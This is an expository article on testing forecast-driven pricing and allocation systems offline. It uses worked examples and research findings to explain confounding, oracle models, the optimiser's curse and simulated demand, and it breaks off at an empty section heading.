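# Testing forecast-driven pricing and allocation systems on simulated demand: what offline validation can and cannot show

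## Systems that set prices or share out goods from a forecast, and the ways to test them

A forecast-driven system is software that uses a prediction to set prices or share out scarce goods. A model trained on past records predicts how people will respond to each option, and an optimiser, a program that searches for the best option within given limits, makes the choice. Operations researchers call this "predict-then-optimise". Airlines price seat upgrades this way, and retailers use it to plan discounts. Where the goods are not for sale, as with donated organs or school places, the optimiser chooses a rule for who receives what, and the model may predict which patients will accept an offered kidney or which schools families will request.

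The builders of such a system want to know whether it would make better decisions than the current ones before they switch it on, but their records cover only what happened under the current decisions. An offline test, meaning a test without live customers, therefore needs a substitute for the missing outcomes, and the methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### The two parts

Suppose a shop has 100 jackets to clear and three candidate prices. Its model predicts demand for 150 jackets at £40, 110 at £50 and 70 at £60. The optimiser caps each prediction at the 100 jackets in stock and multiplies it by the price, which gives £4,000, £5,000 and £4,200, so it chooses £50. Without the stock limit, it would have chosen £40, which gives £6,000. In symbols, the optimiser chooses the price *p* that maximises *p* × min(*d*(*p*), *s*), where *d*(*p*) is the predicted demand at that price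 and *s* is the stock.

*Elasticity Based Demand Forecasting and Price Optimization for Online Retail* (Liu and Sustik, 2021) describes a simple system at Walmart Labs that estimates how demand responds to price, then solves for the best price from a fixed list in each of several periods. Larger systems keep the same two parts and add limits on what the solver can choose. PepsiCo runs two of them, described in *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues, 2026). The first fills a promotional calendar. Its model predicts weekly sales from the depth and type of discount, the season and the product. Its solver then picks one offer, or none, for every product group in every week, leaving enough weeks between offers that shoppers do not simply stock up. The hardest calendars, with more than 90 product groups over a full year, take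 seven to nine hours to solve. The second system sets everyday prices from estimated elasticities, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by one per cent.

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to a decision. "£50 in the city branches, £40 elsewhere" is a policy, and so is a manager's habit of marking down whatever has not sold by March. Some optimisers produce a policy that people can read. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline system in which a model predicts the chance that a passenger buys a seat upgrade at each of some 10 to 25 prices. An optimiser then turns those predictions into at most 50 written rules per market, a limit the airline set so that its staff could audit them.

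### Why a more accurate forecast can pick a worse price

Suppose the true demand for the jackets, which nobody at the shop knows, is 150, 90 and 80, and a rival model overstates it by 30 per cent at every price.

| Price | True demand | True revenue | First model's forecast | Revenue it implies | Rival model's forecast | Revenue it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 150 | £4,000 | 150 | £4,000 | 195 | £4,000 |
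| £50 | 90 | £4,500 | 110 | £5,000 | 117 | £5,000 |
| £60 | 80 | £4,800 | 70 | £4,200 | 104 | £6,000 |

The first model is more accurate at all three prices, but it leads the shop to charge £50 when the best price is £60. The rival model is badly wrong at all three, but its errors happen to leave £60 ranked first, so the shop charges the right price.

Regret and lift both measure the quality of a decision. Regret is the shortfall against the best possible policy, and it is £300 for the first model and zero for the rival. Lift is the gain over the current policy. If the shop charges £40 today, the first model's choice has a lift of £500, or 12.5 per cent, but its regret is still £300. A team that reports only lift can therefore leave out a large shortfall.

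Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on training forecasts for the decisions they feed, gives an example with two roads. One road always costs 1. The other's cost depends on a number *x* that summarizes conditions such as the weather, and the driver needs to know only whether that cost is above or below 1. The model with the smallest squared error tracks the costs well over the whole range, but it puts the point where the driver should switch roads at *x* = 4 instead of near 1. A model with a visibly worse fit puts it in the right place. Real weather models have the same problem. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found that the ranking of two forecasting systems could change between decision tasks that looked alike.

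Before training any model, a team can work out how accurate its forecasts need to be for a given decision. Smet (2025), in *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, takes cases whose true answers are known, corrupts those answers at a chosen error rate, feeds the corrupted answers to the optimiser and records the regret. Repeating this at many error rates shows how regret changes with forecast error. Hospital researchers did something similar for a blood bank, where the forecast was whether issued platelets would be returned unused.

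Forecast accuracy is still useful. If the predicted revenue is within *e* of the true revenue at every candidate price, regret cannot exceed 2*e*, because the forecast overestimates revenue at the chosen price by at most *e* and underestimates it at the best price by at most *e*. But teams usually judge a forecast by its held-out error, the prediction error on records they kept out of training. Those records contain only the prices that the shop charged, so a low held-out error does not show that the forecast is accurate at other candidate prices.

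### What the records leave out

Logged data record past situations, the decision taken in each and the outcome that followed. If a shop charged £40 last March, its log contains that month's sales at £40. Sales at £60 in the same month are a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under a decision that nobody took. The log does not contain them, and further logging under the same policy will not add them. *Loss Functions for Discrete Contextual Pricing with Observational Data* (2021) describes the same gap for individual customers, where a seller observes only whether each customer bought at the price offered.

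Setting prices differs from an ordinary prediction task because the optimiser varies the price, and so relies on the model's predictions at prices the retailer has not charged before. Loh, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), who built the discounting system at the online fashion retailer ASOS, make this point in *Promotheus*.

Confounding, which arises when past decisions and outcomes share a cause, makes matters worse. A shop that raises umbrella prices on wet days will also sell more umbrellas on those days, and a model without weather data will learn that expensive umbrellas sell better. Drissi and colleagues warn that airlines tend to charge more for upgrades where they expect strong demand, so a naive model may infer that demand rises with price. At the fashion retailer ASOS, the deepest discounts went to the stock that was selling worst, and models learned to associate low prices with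 low sales. The standard remedy is to record everything that influenced both price and sales and adjust for it, but it is impossible to tell from the log whether anything is missing. In fashion, some influences usually are missing. Loh and colleagues mention items that suddenly become popular on social media.

Support is the range of decisions that the logged data contain for a given kind of case. If a shop has only ever sold jackets between £45 and £55, a forecast of sales at £80 relies on a guess about the shape of the demand curve. Support can be narrow for some customers and wide for others, since a firm that already varies its prices will have shown some people certain prices many times and other prices almost never. It can also be missing altogether for new products. *Analytics for an Online Retailer* reports that Rue La La, an online seller of discounted designer clothes, made most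 of its revenue from products it had never sold before, so forecasts for them had to use the sales history of other items.

Sales logs also miss demand that exceeds stock. When 110 people want a jacket and the shop has 100, the log shows 100 sales. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) treats this problem, called censoring, as a central obstacle to learning from old data, because the data don't show how much profit the shop missed.

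PepsiCo's everyday-price model must explain more than 60 per cent of the variation in past sales, with an overall bias under 10 per cent, and its elasticities should fall between −2.5 and 0. Planners then compare its recommendations with what they did before. These checks will catch a demand curve that slopes the wrong way, but a curve with a believable but incorrect slope would pass.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

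Papers on this subject use the word "oracle" for two quite different things. An oracle model is a demand or behaviour model that a test treats as the truth, so that it can score decisions that nobody ever took. An oracle policy is the best decision rule for someone who knew the true demand. The first is a simulator and the second a benchmark. In the jacket table, the "true demand" column does the work of an oracle model, and "charge £60" is the oracle policy. When *Deep Generative Demand Learning for Newsvendor and Pricing* (2024) reports the profit difference from the "oracle inventory", it is using the benchmark sense. (Liu's tutorial has a third sense, common among optimisation researchers, in which an oracle is any solver that returns the best decision for given inputs.)

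A researcher can work out the best policy according to an oracle model, but how well that policy works in the shop depends on how closely the model matches the customers.

### Why teams avoid live trials

The obvious way to observe an unobserved outcome is to produce it, for example by charging £60 to randomly chosen customers and recording how they respond. Firms run such experiments less often than an outsider might expect.

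Firms test new policies offline partly because live trials can be expensive and slow. If the new policy is bad, the firm loses sales during the trial. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) notes that an A/B test, which randomly shows each user one of two versions, usually runs for several weeks because behaviour differs from day to day and small effects need many observations. PepsiCo revises its everyday prices only once or twice a year, so a trial of a new price list could take up most of a planning cycle.

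Charging people different prices for the same thing also causes problems of its own. From 2023 the grocery-delivery company Instacart let retailers run random price tests on its shoppers. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups then found a single store selling a dozen eggs at five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart dropped the tests in December 2025, as the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) recounts. By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, had questioned the company about its testing tool, Godoy reported for Reuters.

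The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), issued in August, would have sellers disclose when they use a shopper's personal data to set a price, in markets where people expect one price for all. The FTC accepts in the statement that credit and insurance must be priced person by person. In October the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to supply information on the practice, and New York and New Jersey have passed laws to curb it, according to *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. Price experiments that assign prices by lottery use no personal data, so the proposed statement is not aimed at them, but they also break shoppers' expectation that everyone sees the same price.

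Drissi and colleagues ruled out a randomised trial at their airline on legal and fairness grounds. They also rejected alternating old and new prices over time, because passengers book far ahead and it would have been unclear which sales to attribute to which prices.

Some allocation rules are hard to test on only part of a population because people compete for the same goods. If half the patients on a kidney waiting list followed a new rule, every extra kidney that half received would be one fewer for the other half. The difference between the halves would therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the whole country followed the rule. The same problem arises with school places.

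### The ways to test

The simplest way to simulate customers is to write an equation for demand, generate sales from it and give the system only the resulting records. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (2023) does this with weekly demand that depends on price, product and season. To introduce confounding, it has a simulated manager set prices by projecting, from the last four weeks of sales, when the stock will run out. Models are then tested on their forecasts at discounts the manager did not choose. The researchers know every counterfactual outcome because they wrote the equation, but the customers are made up.

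A fitted oracle, which is a second demand model trained on real logged data, is closer to a real market. Researchers treat its predictions as the true demand and use them to score the system's decisions. Any errors in the oracle affect the scores, and an oracle trained on similar records may well make the same errors as the system under test.

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy from data logged under an old one, and in its basic form needs no demand model. If the shop drew its price at random each morning and charged £60 on one day in four, the total takings from the £60 days, multiplied by four, estimate what it would have earned by charging £60 every day. If the old policy chose £60 more often in some situations than in others, the multiplier changes with the situation. The method can't evaluate a price the old policy never used, because that price has a probability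 of zero and therefore no multiplier. Drissi and colleagues had this problem when their pilot introduced new prices, and for those they relied on the demand model alone.

A wholesaler can test a new restocking rule by replaying a log of daily orders and counting the shortages. This is sound if demand is exogenous, meaning that the system's decisions do not affect it. That assumption is often reasonable for back-room stock levels, but it fails for prices.

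Simulated customers are programs that react to the system's actions, round after round. In *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*, Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022) survey simulators for software that suggests items to users, and describe them as a compromise between estimates from logs and live experiments. Researchers can change the simulated customers' tastes or the state of the market at will. They can also follow feedback, as when today's recommendations shape the clicks that train tomorrow's model. More recently, researchers have used language models as the simulated customers.

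Sometimes an agency simulates a rule, adopts it and keeps recording outcomes. It can then measure the simulation gap, the difference between the outcome a simulator predicted for a policy and the outcome the policy had in the world. A backtest applies the same idea to old data. PepsiCo's analysts train a forecast on records up to a certain date, compare its predictions with the weeks that followed, then move the date forward and repeat. This tests the forecast under the prices PepsiCo actually charged, but doesn't show what sales would have been under the optimiser's prices.

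Researchers judge other tests against the live randomised trial, because random assignment does not depend on the weather, the season or a product's popularity. A trial can involve only some of the prices. At ASOS, Loh and colleagues randomly chose a share of discounted products and priced them with a simple stock-based rule instead of the demand-based optimiser. This showed what the demand model was adding and gave them new sales records at prices the optimiser would not have chosen.

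## Why a demand model is a weak judge of decisions made from similar data

A fitted demand model can estimate revenue at any price, including prices that no shop has ever charged. But if it shares the errors of the system it scores, the test can show a gain that would not occur with real customers. A little algebra shows which of the model's errors matter.

### The error in a reported lift

Let *V*(new) and *V*(old) be the true values of the new and the current policy, for instance in revenue per day, and let *V*ₒ(new) and *V*ₒ(old) be their values under the oracle model. A study that uses the oracle reports the lift as

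*V*ₒ(new) − *V*ₒ(old).

The firm cares about *V*(new) − *V*(old). Subtracting the true lift from the reported one gives

error in lift = [*V*ₒ(new) − *V*(new)] − [*V*ₒ(old) − *V*(old)],

which is the oracle's error on the new policy minus its error on the old one.

Any error of the same size under both policies cancels. If the oracle leaves out £50 a day of gift-card sales that don't depend on the price, both values are £50 too low and the lift is right. An oracle that overstates revenue by 10 per cent at every price still gives the right percentage lift. Errors in how customers respond to the decision do not cancel, because the two policies make different decisions. Even a constant error in the number of items sold distorts the lift when the policies set different prices. If the oracle predicts ten sales a day too many, it overstates daily revenue by £80 at a price of £8 and by £140 at £14.

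A hypothetical shop charges £8 on average. At a price of £*p*, its true average demand is 100 − 5*p* items a day, so each £1 increase reduces sales by five. But the manager raises the price on busy days. When the price is £1 higher, the larger crowd typically buys two more items, so recorded sales fall by only three per pound and follow 84 − 3*p*.

The system fits that line perfectly and finds the price that maximises *p* × (84 − 3*p*). It charges £14 and forecasts revenue of £588 a day, compared with £480 at £8. Researchers then test it with an oracle, a different type of model fitted to the same records, whose estimate of demand is 88 − 3.5*p*.

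| Demand curve | Revenue at £8 | Sales at £14 | Revenue at £14 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's forecast, 84 − 3*p* | £480 | 42 | £588 | +22.5% |
| Oracle model, 88 − 3.5*p* | £480 | 39 | £546 | +13.75% |
| True demand, 100 − 5*p* | £480 | 30 | £420 | −12.5% |

The test looks sceptical because it cuts the forecast gain by more than a third, but the gain is still £66 a day in the test, while revenue in the shop falls by £60 a day. The oracle is exactly right about revenue at the old price and £126 too high at the new one, so it overstates the lift by £126. The system reaches 98.7 per cent of the oracle's own optimum, which is £553 at a price of about £12.57. The best price in the shop was £10, for a gain of 4.2 per cent. The 98.7 per cent measures how closely the two models agree, and they agree because they learned from the same busy days.

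Held-out error does not reveal the problem. The same manager raised prices on busy days in the held-out weeks too, so the curve that best predicts sales on those days is 84 − 3*p*. For each pound that the price moves away from £8, the oracle's line departs from the recorded average by half a sale and the true demand line by two sales. The true line's squared departure is sixteen times as large, so a team that chose its oracle by held-out error would reject the true demand curve. Even a million days of records would only make the estimate of 84 − 3*p* more precise.

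### Two demand curves, one set of records

A quantity is identified if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it, and the best price often isn't identified. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) shows this with two consultants, Alice and Bob, who advise a campus shop on the price of a hoodie. The hoodie costs the shop $19, and the shop has always sold it for either $20 or $28.

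Alice uses the average sales on $20 days and on $28 days as the demand at those prices. This gives an expected profit of $1.11 a day at $20 and $1.00 at $28, so Alice recommends $20. Bob's model reproduces the recorded frequency of every combination of price and sales just as exactly, but it gives $1.07 at $20 and $1.36 at $28, so Bob recommends $28. The records cannot identify the best price, even though they also fit a straight-line regression that meets the textbook conditions, including errors that average zero at every price.

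Choosing between Alice's and Bob's models requires knowing how the shop set its prices. If it set them at random, only Alice's model can be right. If it tended to cut the price to $20 on days with a big home game, and nothing else linked price and demand, only Bob's can be. An oracle fitted to prices and sales would reproduce Alice's model, so it would confirm her price in either case.

Ignoring this can leave a seller with no revenue. In a market simulated by Bertsimas and Kallus, the price that looks best in the records is 4.33, but the best price is actually 2.50. Average demand at 4.33 is zero, so the seller earns nothing instead of the 31.25 it would earn at 2.50.

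The outcome is often much milder, and Bertsimas and Kallus also prove guarantees for the ordinary approach of fitting sales to price and optimising. Suppose true demand is a falling straight line, and confounding never shifts recorded demand by more than a fraction *γ* of the market size, meaning the highest average demand at any allowed price. The chosen price then earns at least 1 − 4*γ* − 4*γ*^1.5 − *γ*² of the best possible profit. This guaranteed share is about 96 per cent when *γ* is 1 per cent and 46 per cent when it is 10 per cent, and it falls to zero when *γ* is around 17 per cent. These are worst cases, and the busy-day shop, whose records are off by 12 sales at £14 in a market of 100, still takes 84 per cent of the best revenue. However, *γ* generally cannot be estimated from the records.

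The direction of the confounding also matters. Many firms advertise and discount at the same time, so low prices coincide with high demand and customers look more price-sensitive than they are. For this case, under some further conditions on the distribution, Bertsimas and Kallus prove a floor that holds however strong the confounding is. The floor is one minus the square of the ratio of average sales to market size, so with average sales of 60 in a market of 100 it is 64 per cent. It does not apply when a manager raises prices because demand is strong.

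### Testing whether a model is good enough for the decision

A wrong demand curve can still lead to a good price, as the rival model did for the jackets. For this reason, Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi (2010) test the price instead of the curve in *Testing the Validity of a Demand Model*. They fit the simple model and find the price it recommends. They then estimate the profit curve directly from the records by averaging the profits on sales at nearby prices, without assuming any particular shape. The test statistic is the estimated profit at the peak of that curve minus the estimated profit at the model's price. The test rejects the model if this gap is larger than chance would explain. Noisy records and a flat profit curve both make rejection harder.

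Besbes and colleagues applied the profit test to a year of offers from an online car-loan company, where the price is the interest rate. They tested a logit model, a standard S-shaped curve for the chance that a customer says yes. A conventional test of fit rejected the logit in four of eight cases, and the profit test rejected it in one. Some cases had only about 300 records, so passing the test there is weak evidence. The researchers say that a pass does not show that the model or the price is right.

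A bigger difficulty is that the benchmark profit curve comes from the same records. The test would detect no problem in the busy-day shop, because the recorded profit curve peaks at exactly £14.

Bertsimas and Kallus reexamined car-loan data. They argued that a lender sets rates using facts that also affect whether the applicant accepts, and they adjusted for the recorded ones: credit score, loan amount and term, whether the car was new or used, and any earlier loan being refinanced. Against this benchmark, the logit's rates earned significantly less than the best rates in 9 of 16 customer groups, and a more flexible model's rates did so in 13. The rates from a model that accounted for how the lender had chosen its rates did so in only two. On average, that model recovered 36 per cent of the profit that the logit lost and 70 per cent of what the flexible model lost. These results assume that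 the recorded facts include everything the lender used to set its rates.

### The optimiser's curse

The errors described so far would persist even with unlimited data. Limited data add another error, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) made widely known. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if the estimate for each option is unbiased.

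*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2020) covers the same result. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. That true value is at least as high as the true value of the option the optimiser picked. So on average the highest estimate is at or above the true value of the option picked.

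In Smith and Winkler's illustration, three options are each worth zero, and their independent estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and with ten options it would average about 1.54. The overestimate shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than the original paper stated. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. Neighbouring prices usually have similar values, so the overestimate tends to be larger, although fitting a single curve makes their errors move together, which reduces it.

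An oracle whose errors are independent of the system's removes the curse from the score, because those errors did not affect which price was chosen and so average zero at that price. If the errors are correlated, part of the curse remains. In the three-option case with a correlation of 0.5, the oracle would overstate the winner by about 0.42. The estimate for the current policy is not inflated in this way, because nobody chose that policy for its high estimate, so the full overstatement is added to the estimated lift.

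Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, as did a similar article a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of the later article. Before comparing options, the analyst pulls each estimate towards the average of all the estimates, and pulls harder when they are noisy. If the noise is as large as the real differences between options, each estimate moves halfway to the average. A simpler precaution is to choose the price using one half of the records and score it on the other. Both remedies deal with chance errors, but neither would have helped the busy-day shop, because the manager's habit affects both halves of its records.

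### The inverse crime

Physicists call it an "inverse crime" to test a method on data that its own model produced. An inverse problem involves working out causes from effects, such as the position of a mirror from the wave it reflects, or demand from sales. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) defines the crime as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to make the data and to invert them. Colton and Kress, who coined the phrase in a textbook, insisted that simulated data come from "a forward solver which has no connection to the inverse solver".

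The most obvious inverse crime in pricing is to generate sales from a straight-line demand curve and then test a system that fits straight lines to them. The problem is less obvious when the oracle, the demand model that scores decisions, is fitted to real records. Wirgin sees no risk of inverse crime with real measurements, because nobody knows the process that produced them. But an oracle test uses the real records only to train the models, and the score comes from the oracle.

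Specialists guard against the inverse crime by changing the simulator. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that image the inside of a body from electrical measurements on its surface, recommends simulating the data on a much finer grid, unrelated to the one used for the reconstruction. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing hidden objects from scattered waves, which was trained on data from one numerical scheme and tested on data from coarser ones. The simulated measurements differed by up to 10 per cent between schemes, but the adjoints that give the method its name hardly changed.

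This precaution makes sense in physics because both simulators solve an equation that people have good reason to believe. Demand has no such equation. Replacing a neural-network oracle with one built from decision trees is like changing the grid in a physics simulation, and it doesn't remove the confounding in the records.

There are two defences of the practice. One appears in *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015), which compares ways of training image-restoration software on synthetic pictures from a single process. The paper concedes that it could be accused of the inverse crime, but argues that a different process might lower every method's quality and should still leave the ranking intact. The ranking did hold in its tests with different amounts of blur. By the lift formula, the same defence works for pricing when the oracle's error is about equal for all the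 policies compared, as it might be for two policies that charge nearly the same prices. But the oracle for the busy-day shop wrongly ranks £14 above £8.

Wirgin argues that the inverse crime can be informative. In the mirror example, a wave of one frequency fits infinitely many mirror positions, even when the same exact model generates and inverts the data. Adding a second frequency identifies the right position. A method that cannot find a unique answer under such easy conditions has a real problem. The hoodie shop is in the same position, with its record of home games serving as the second frequency. An oracle test can likewise expose a bad system, but a pass is hard to interpret.

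### Finding the true response to price

One way to estimate the effect of price is to use price changes that had nothing to do with customers. Suppose the busy-day shop's supplier adds a surcharge on some days, regardless of how busy the shop is, and the manager passes it on by raising the price £1. Surcharge days are as busy as other days on average, but they have five fewer sales. Comparing the two gives the true slope of −5, and a system that used it would charge £10.

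Economists call the surcharge an instrument. In *Personalized Pricing with Invalid Instrumental Variables*, Miao, Qi and colleagues (2023) state the conditions for a valid instrument in pricing terms. It must move the price, be unrelated to customers' unobserved willingness to pay, and affect revenue only through the price. A surcharge that came every December would break the second condition.

The last one, the exclusion restriction, is the hardest to meet. At a car lender, the natural candidates for an instrument are terms the lender sets itself, such as the advertised annual rate, and applicants may react to that rate directly as well as to the total cost of the loan. Miao and colleagues therefore replace exclusion with another condition: the unrecorded factors behind customers' price sensitivity must be separate from those the lender used to set prices. Their method also requires the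 instrument to change how widely prices vary. They consider the new condition plausible where business rules drove the prices, but judging whether it holds requires knowing how the firm works, as it did for Alice and Bob.

*Tests for Price Endogeneity in Differentiated Product Models* (Kim and Petrin, 2014) provides a partial check of whether prices responded to anything missing from the records. If they did not, the part of each price that recorded demand and cost factors fail to predict should not help explain demand once the analyst has accounted for the price itself.

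The firm can also make its own instrument by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to raise or lower the price by £1. The coin changes the price, has no connection with the crowd and affects sales only through the price. Bertsimas and Kallus show that the confounding error is exactly zero when prices are chosen at random. In the busy-day shop this would cost about £5 a day, or 1 per cent of revenue. If sales at a given price vary by about 20 from day to day, telling a slope of −5 from one of −3 would take around 400 days of trading, for example 20 branches for 20 days. An oracle fitted to the coin-toss variation would not contain the system's error, but it would still have to extrapolate from £9 to £14 by assuming that demand is a straight line.

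Firms that can't experiment can still report a range of possible revenues. *A Tale of Two Cities* (Bian, Wang and Qi, 2024) assumes only that demand never rises with price, so demand at a price nobody charged must lie between the demands at the recorded prices on either side. Suppose a shop sells 60 items at £8 and 45 at £11, for revenues of £480 and £495. At £10 it would sell between 45 and 60, for £450 to £600. A seller who maximises worst-case revenue stays at £11. A seller who minimises worst-case regret picks £10, because that choice can lose at most £45, while staying at £11 could miss out on £105. The paper extends both rules to stock sold over several periods, where today's price affects what is left for tomorrow. In simulations and on airline-ticket data, both rules earned more than standard methods for learning from old records.

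The range of possible takings becomes very wide above the highest recorded price. At £14, the same shop could take anywhere from £0 to £630, but an oracle would return a single figure.

These bounds account for missing prices but assume that recorded demand at each price is the true demand at that price. The busy-day shop's log would show 51 sales at £11, which would put demand at £10 between 51 and 60, but the true figure is 50.

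To allow for confounding, the analyst has to bound its strength as well. Suppose the busy-day shop trusts its figure of 60 sales at £8 and believes that each extra pound loses between three and six of them. Revenue at £14 would then be between £336 and £588, which is anywhere from 30 per cent below today's revenue to 22.5 per cent above it. With a straight demand line, revenue stays the same if the sales lost per extra pound equal today's sales divided by the new price. For £14 that is 60 ÷ 14, or about 4.3, which falls inside the believed range, so the shop cannot tell whether the rise would increase revenue. For £10 it is 6, so a rise to £10 would at worst leave revenue unchanged. A modest price change can therefore be safe under every demand curve the firm considers possible, even when the price that looks best under one of those curves could reduce revenue.

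### When nobody knows how biased the records are

How much old records help a seller who keeps learning from live sales depends on how far the seller can trust them. In the favourable case, old and new sales follow the same straight demand line. For this case, Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019) prove in *Online Pricing with Offline Data* that the records help more when there are more of them, when past prices varied more, and when the average past price was far from the best one. Distance from the best price helps because the seller learns about demand while moving towards it. Without any records, the best guarantee on regret over *T* periods grows like √*T*, so a hundred times as many periods bring ten times the total regret. With enough varied records, the guaranteed limit on regret can be much lower.

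The guarantee no longer holds if the old records may follow a different demand line. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025), in *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data*, prove that if a seller has no information about the size of the difference, every pricing policy has a worst case in which regret is at least of order √*T*, so no policy is guaranteed to beat one that ignores the records. The proof assumes that demand is linear in price, the unknown parameters lie in a bounded set, and the best price lies in a known range. It concerns the worst pair of old and new markets, so a particular seller may do better. Zhang and colleagues call the result conservative and suggest that firms can often estimate an upper limit on the difference. An offline test depends on such a limit even more, because it has no live sales to correct it, and the limit has to come from outside the old records.

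Even a known limit on the difference between old and new demand helps only if it is tight. Ignoring constants, the squared distance between the old and new demand parameters must be below about 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of periods, and past prices must have varied enough. In simulations over 1,000 periods, two standard algorithms that treated biased records as accurate built up regret faster than their counterparts that didn't use the records. An algorithm given the size of the bias to within 10 per cent beat them all. When its limit was ten times too loose, it did about as well as a method without records.

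For sellers who don't know a limit on the bias in their old records, Zhang and colleagues propose a short initial trial in which the seller randomly charges a high or a low price. The seller estimates demand from the trial and uses the old records only if they give a similar estimate. In simulations, this method did better than ignoring the records when the bias was small and about equally well when it was large. It did worse when the bias was in between, because the trial was too short to detect the error.

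## Tests on invented demand, where the right answer is known

Researchers who invent the customers can measure a policy's regret exactly. Confounding and missing prices appear only if the researchers put them in.

### Building a market from a formula

Bian and colleagues used invented markets to test their two pricing rules, a cautious rule based on worst-case revenue and a regret rule based on worst-case regret. In each market, a seller has 15 items and 10, 15 or 20 periods to sell them, at any whole-number price from 1 to 10.

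The researchers first specified how demand depends on price in two simulated markets. In one, the number of items that customers want in a period follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with an average of (11 − *p*)/2 at price *p*. Average demand is therefore five items a period at a price of 1 and one item every two periods at a price of 10. In the other market, demand averages (14 − 0.6*p* − 0.05*p*²)/4 and follows a negative binomial distribution, which varies more than a Poisson distribution with the same average.

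They then generated records of 50 selling seasons for each of four imaginary sellers. Three of the sellers picked prices at random, but the first never charged 1, 5 or 10, the second never charged 2, 4 or 8, and the third never charged 3, 6, 7 or 9. The fourth charged about half the best price, so its records contain no price above 5.

Each method learned a policy from those records alone. The comparison methods were a standard cautious method and two general techniques for learning from old records, Conservative Q-Learning and Batch-Constrained Q-Learning. The researchers then ran every policy in the invented market and compared its average revenue with that of the oracle policy.

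The oracle policy comes from working backwards from the last period. In the Poisson market, a seller with one item left in that period should charge 8, which brings in 6.21 on average. A seller with plenty of stock in that period should charge 5 or 6, either of which brings in 15 on average. Over ten periods the 15 items are scarce, so if sales always matched their average, the best plan would be to charge 8 throughout and bring in 120.

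The regret rule earned the most in most settings, and its advantage was clearest with the seller who had charged too little. In several settings it roughly matched the oracle policy, although the records lacked three or four of the ten prices. The three rival methods never chose a missing price. (On airline tickets, where a demand model fitted to the records did the scoring, the regret rule again came first, but the cautious rule fell slightly behind Conservative Q-Learning.)

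This kind of test checks that the code agrees with the mathematics. Bian and colleagues had proved that the cautious rule will not pick a missing price if a higher recorded price gives the lower limit on demand at the missing price. In the simulations, the rule picked a missing price only for the seller who had never charged 10, the highest price.

Tests on invented demand can also show which conditions break a method. Both rules assume that demand never rises with price, so the researchers invented two markets where it does. In the first, average demand climbs from 2.5 items at a price of 5 to 3.4 at a price of 7, then falls again. The regret rule still came first with all four sellers. In the second, demand jumps slightly above a price of 8, and the regret rule came first with only one seller. Bian and colleagues attribute the difference to where the rise occurs, but the level of demand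 at high prices may matter as much. At a price of 10, average demand is still 1.9 items a period in the first market, enough to clear the stock in ten periods, but only 0.18 in the second, so trying high prices there is costly.

Which rule does better also depends on the simulated seller. Records full of prices that were too low favor a rule that tries new ones. Bian and colleagues note that if the best price is already in the records, the regret rule can wrongly abandon it for an untried price, while the cautious rule keeps it.

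None of these markets contains confounding. Three of the sellers set prices at random, which amounts to a randomised trial of the prices they used, and demand in each period depends only on that period's price. Nobody raises prices on busy days and no customer waits for a discount, so a method that would fail in the busy-day shop could do well here. A researcher can add a manager who raises prices when the shop is busy and measure how much worse the method performs, but that will not show whether the manager of a real shop does the same.

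### Choosing how accurate a forecast is

Smet simulates the forecasts rather than the market, by corrupting true answers at a chosen rate. In one test, a machine processes up to 300 jobs of four types with different priorities, and the scheduler must predict each job's type. A simulated classifier with 70 per cent accuracy spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong types. Smet drew 500 sets of predictions for each accuracy level.

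Smet did the same for packing a knapsack with items of uncertain value and for finding the quickest route through a real road network with uncertain congestion. In all three problems, average regret fell as accuracy rose. Better forecasts helped more when the types differed more, because mistaking a job of priority 128 for one of priority 1 does more harm than mistaking an 8 for a 1. Doneda and colleagues, whose method Smet extends, worked out how accurately a model must predict staff absences for the resulting rosters to beat those drawn up without data.

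Solving the optimisation problem hundreds of times is slow, so Smet also tried adding up the regret that each mistake causes on its own. This shortcut was typically within 0.5 per cent of the full simulation for scheduling, but for routes it sometimes gave more than twice the true regret. For example, if misjudging either of two roads would send the driver on the same five-minute detour, misjudging both still adds only five minutes, but the shortcut counts ten.

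Simulation can also show how much data a method needs, where a proof may give only a loose limit. With 300 cases of a type and a target accuracy of 70 per cent, the chance of missing the target by five percentage points or more is about 7 per cent, but Smet's formula guarantees only that it is below 45 per cent.

Smet's simulated mistakes are independent of one another. A real model that misjudges one street will often misjudge neighbouring streets too, so the regret could be quite different at the same accuracy. For pricing, a single accuracy figure also doesn't describe an error in the slope of a demand curve.

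### When the design decides the winner

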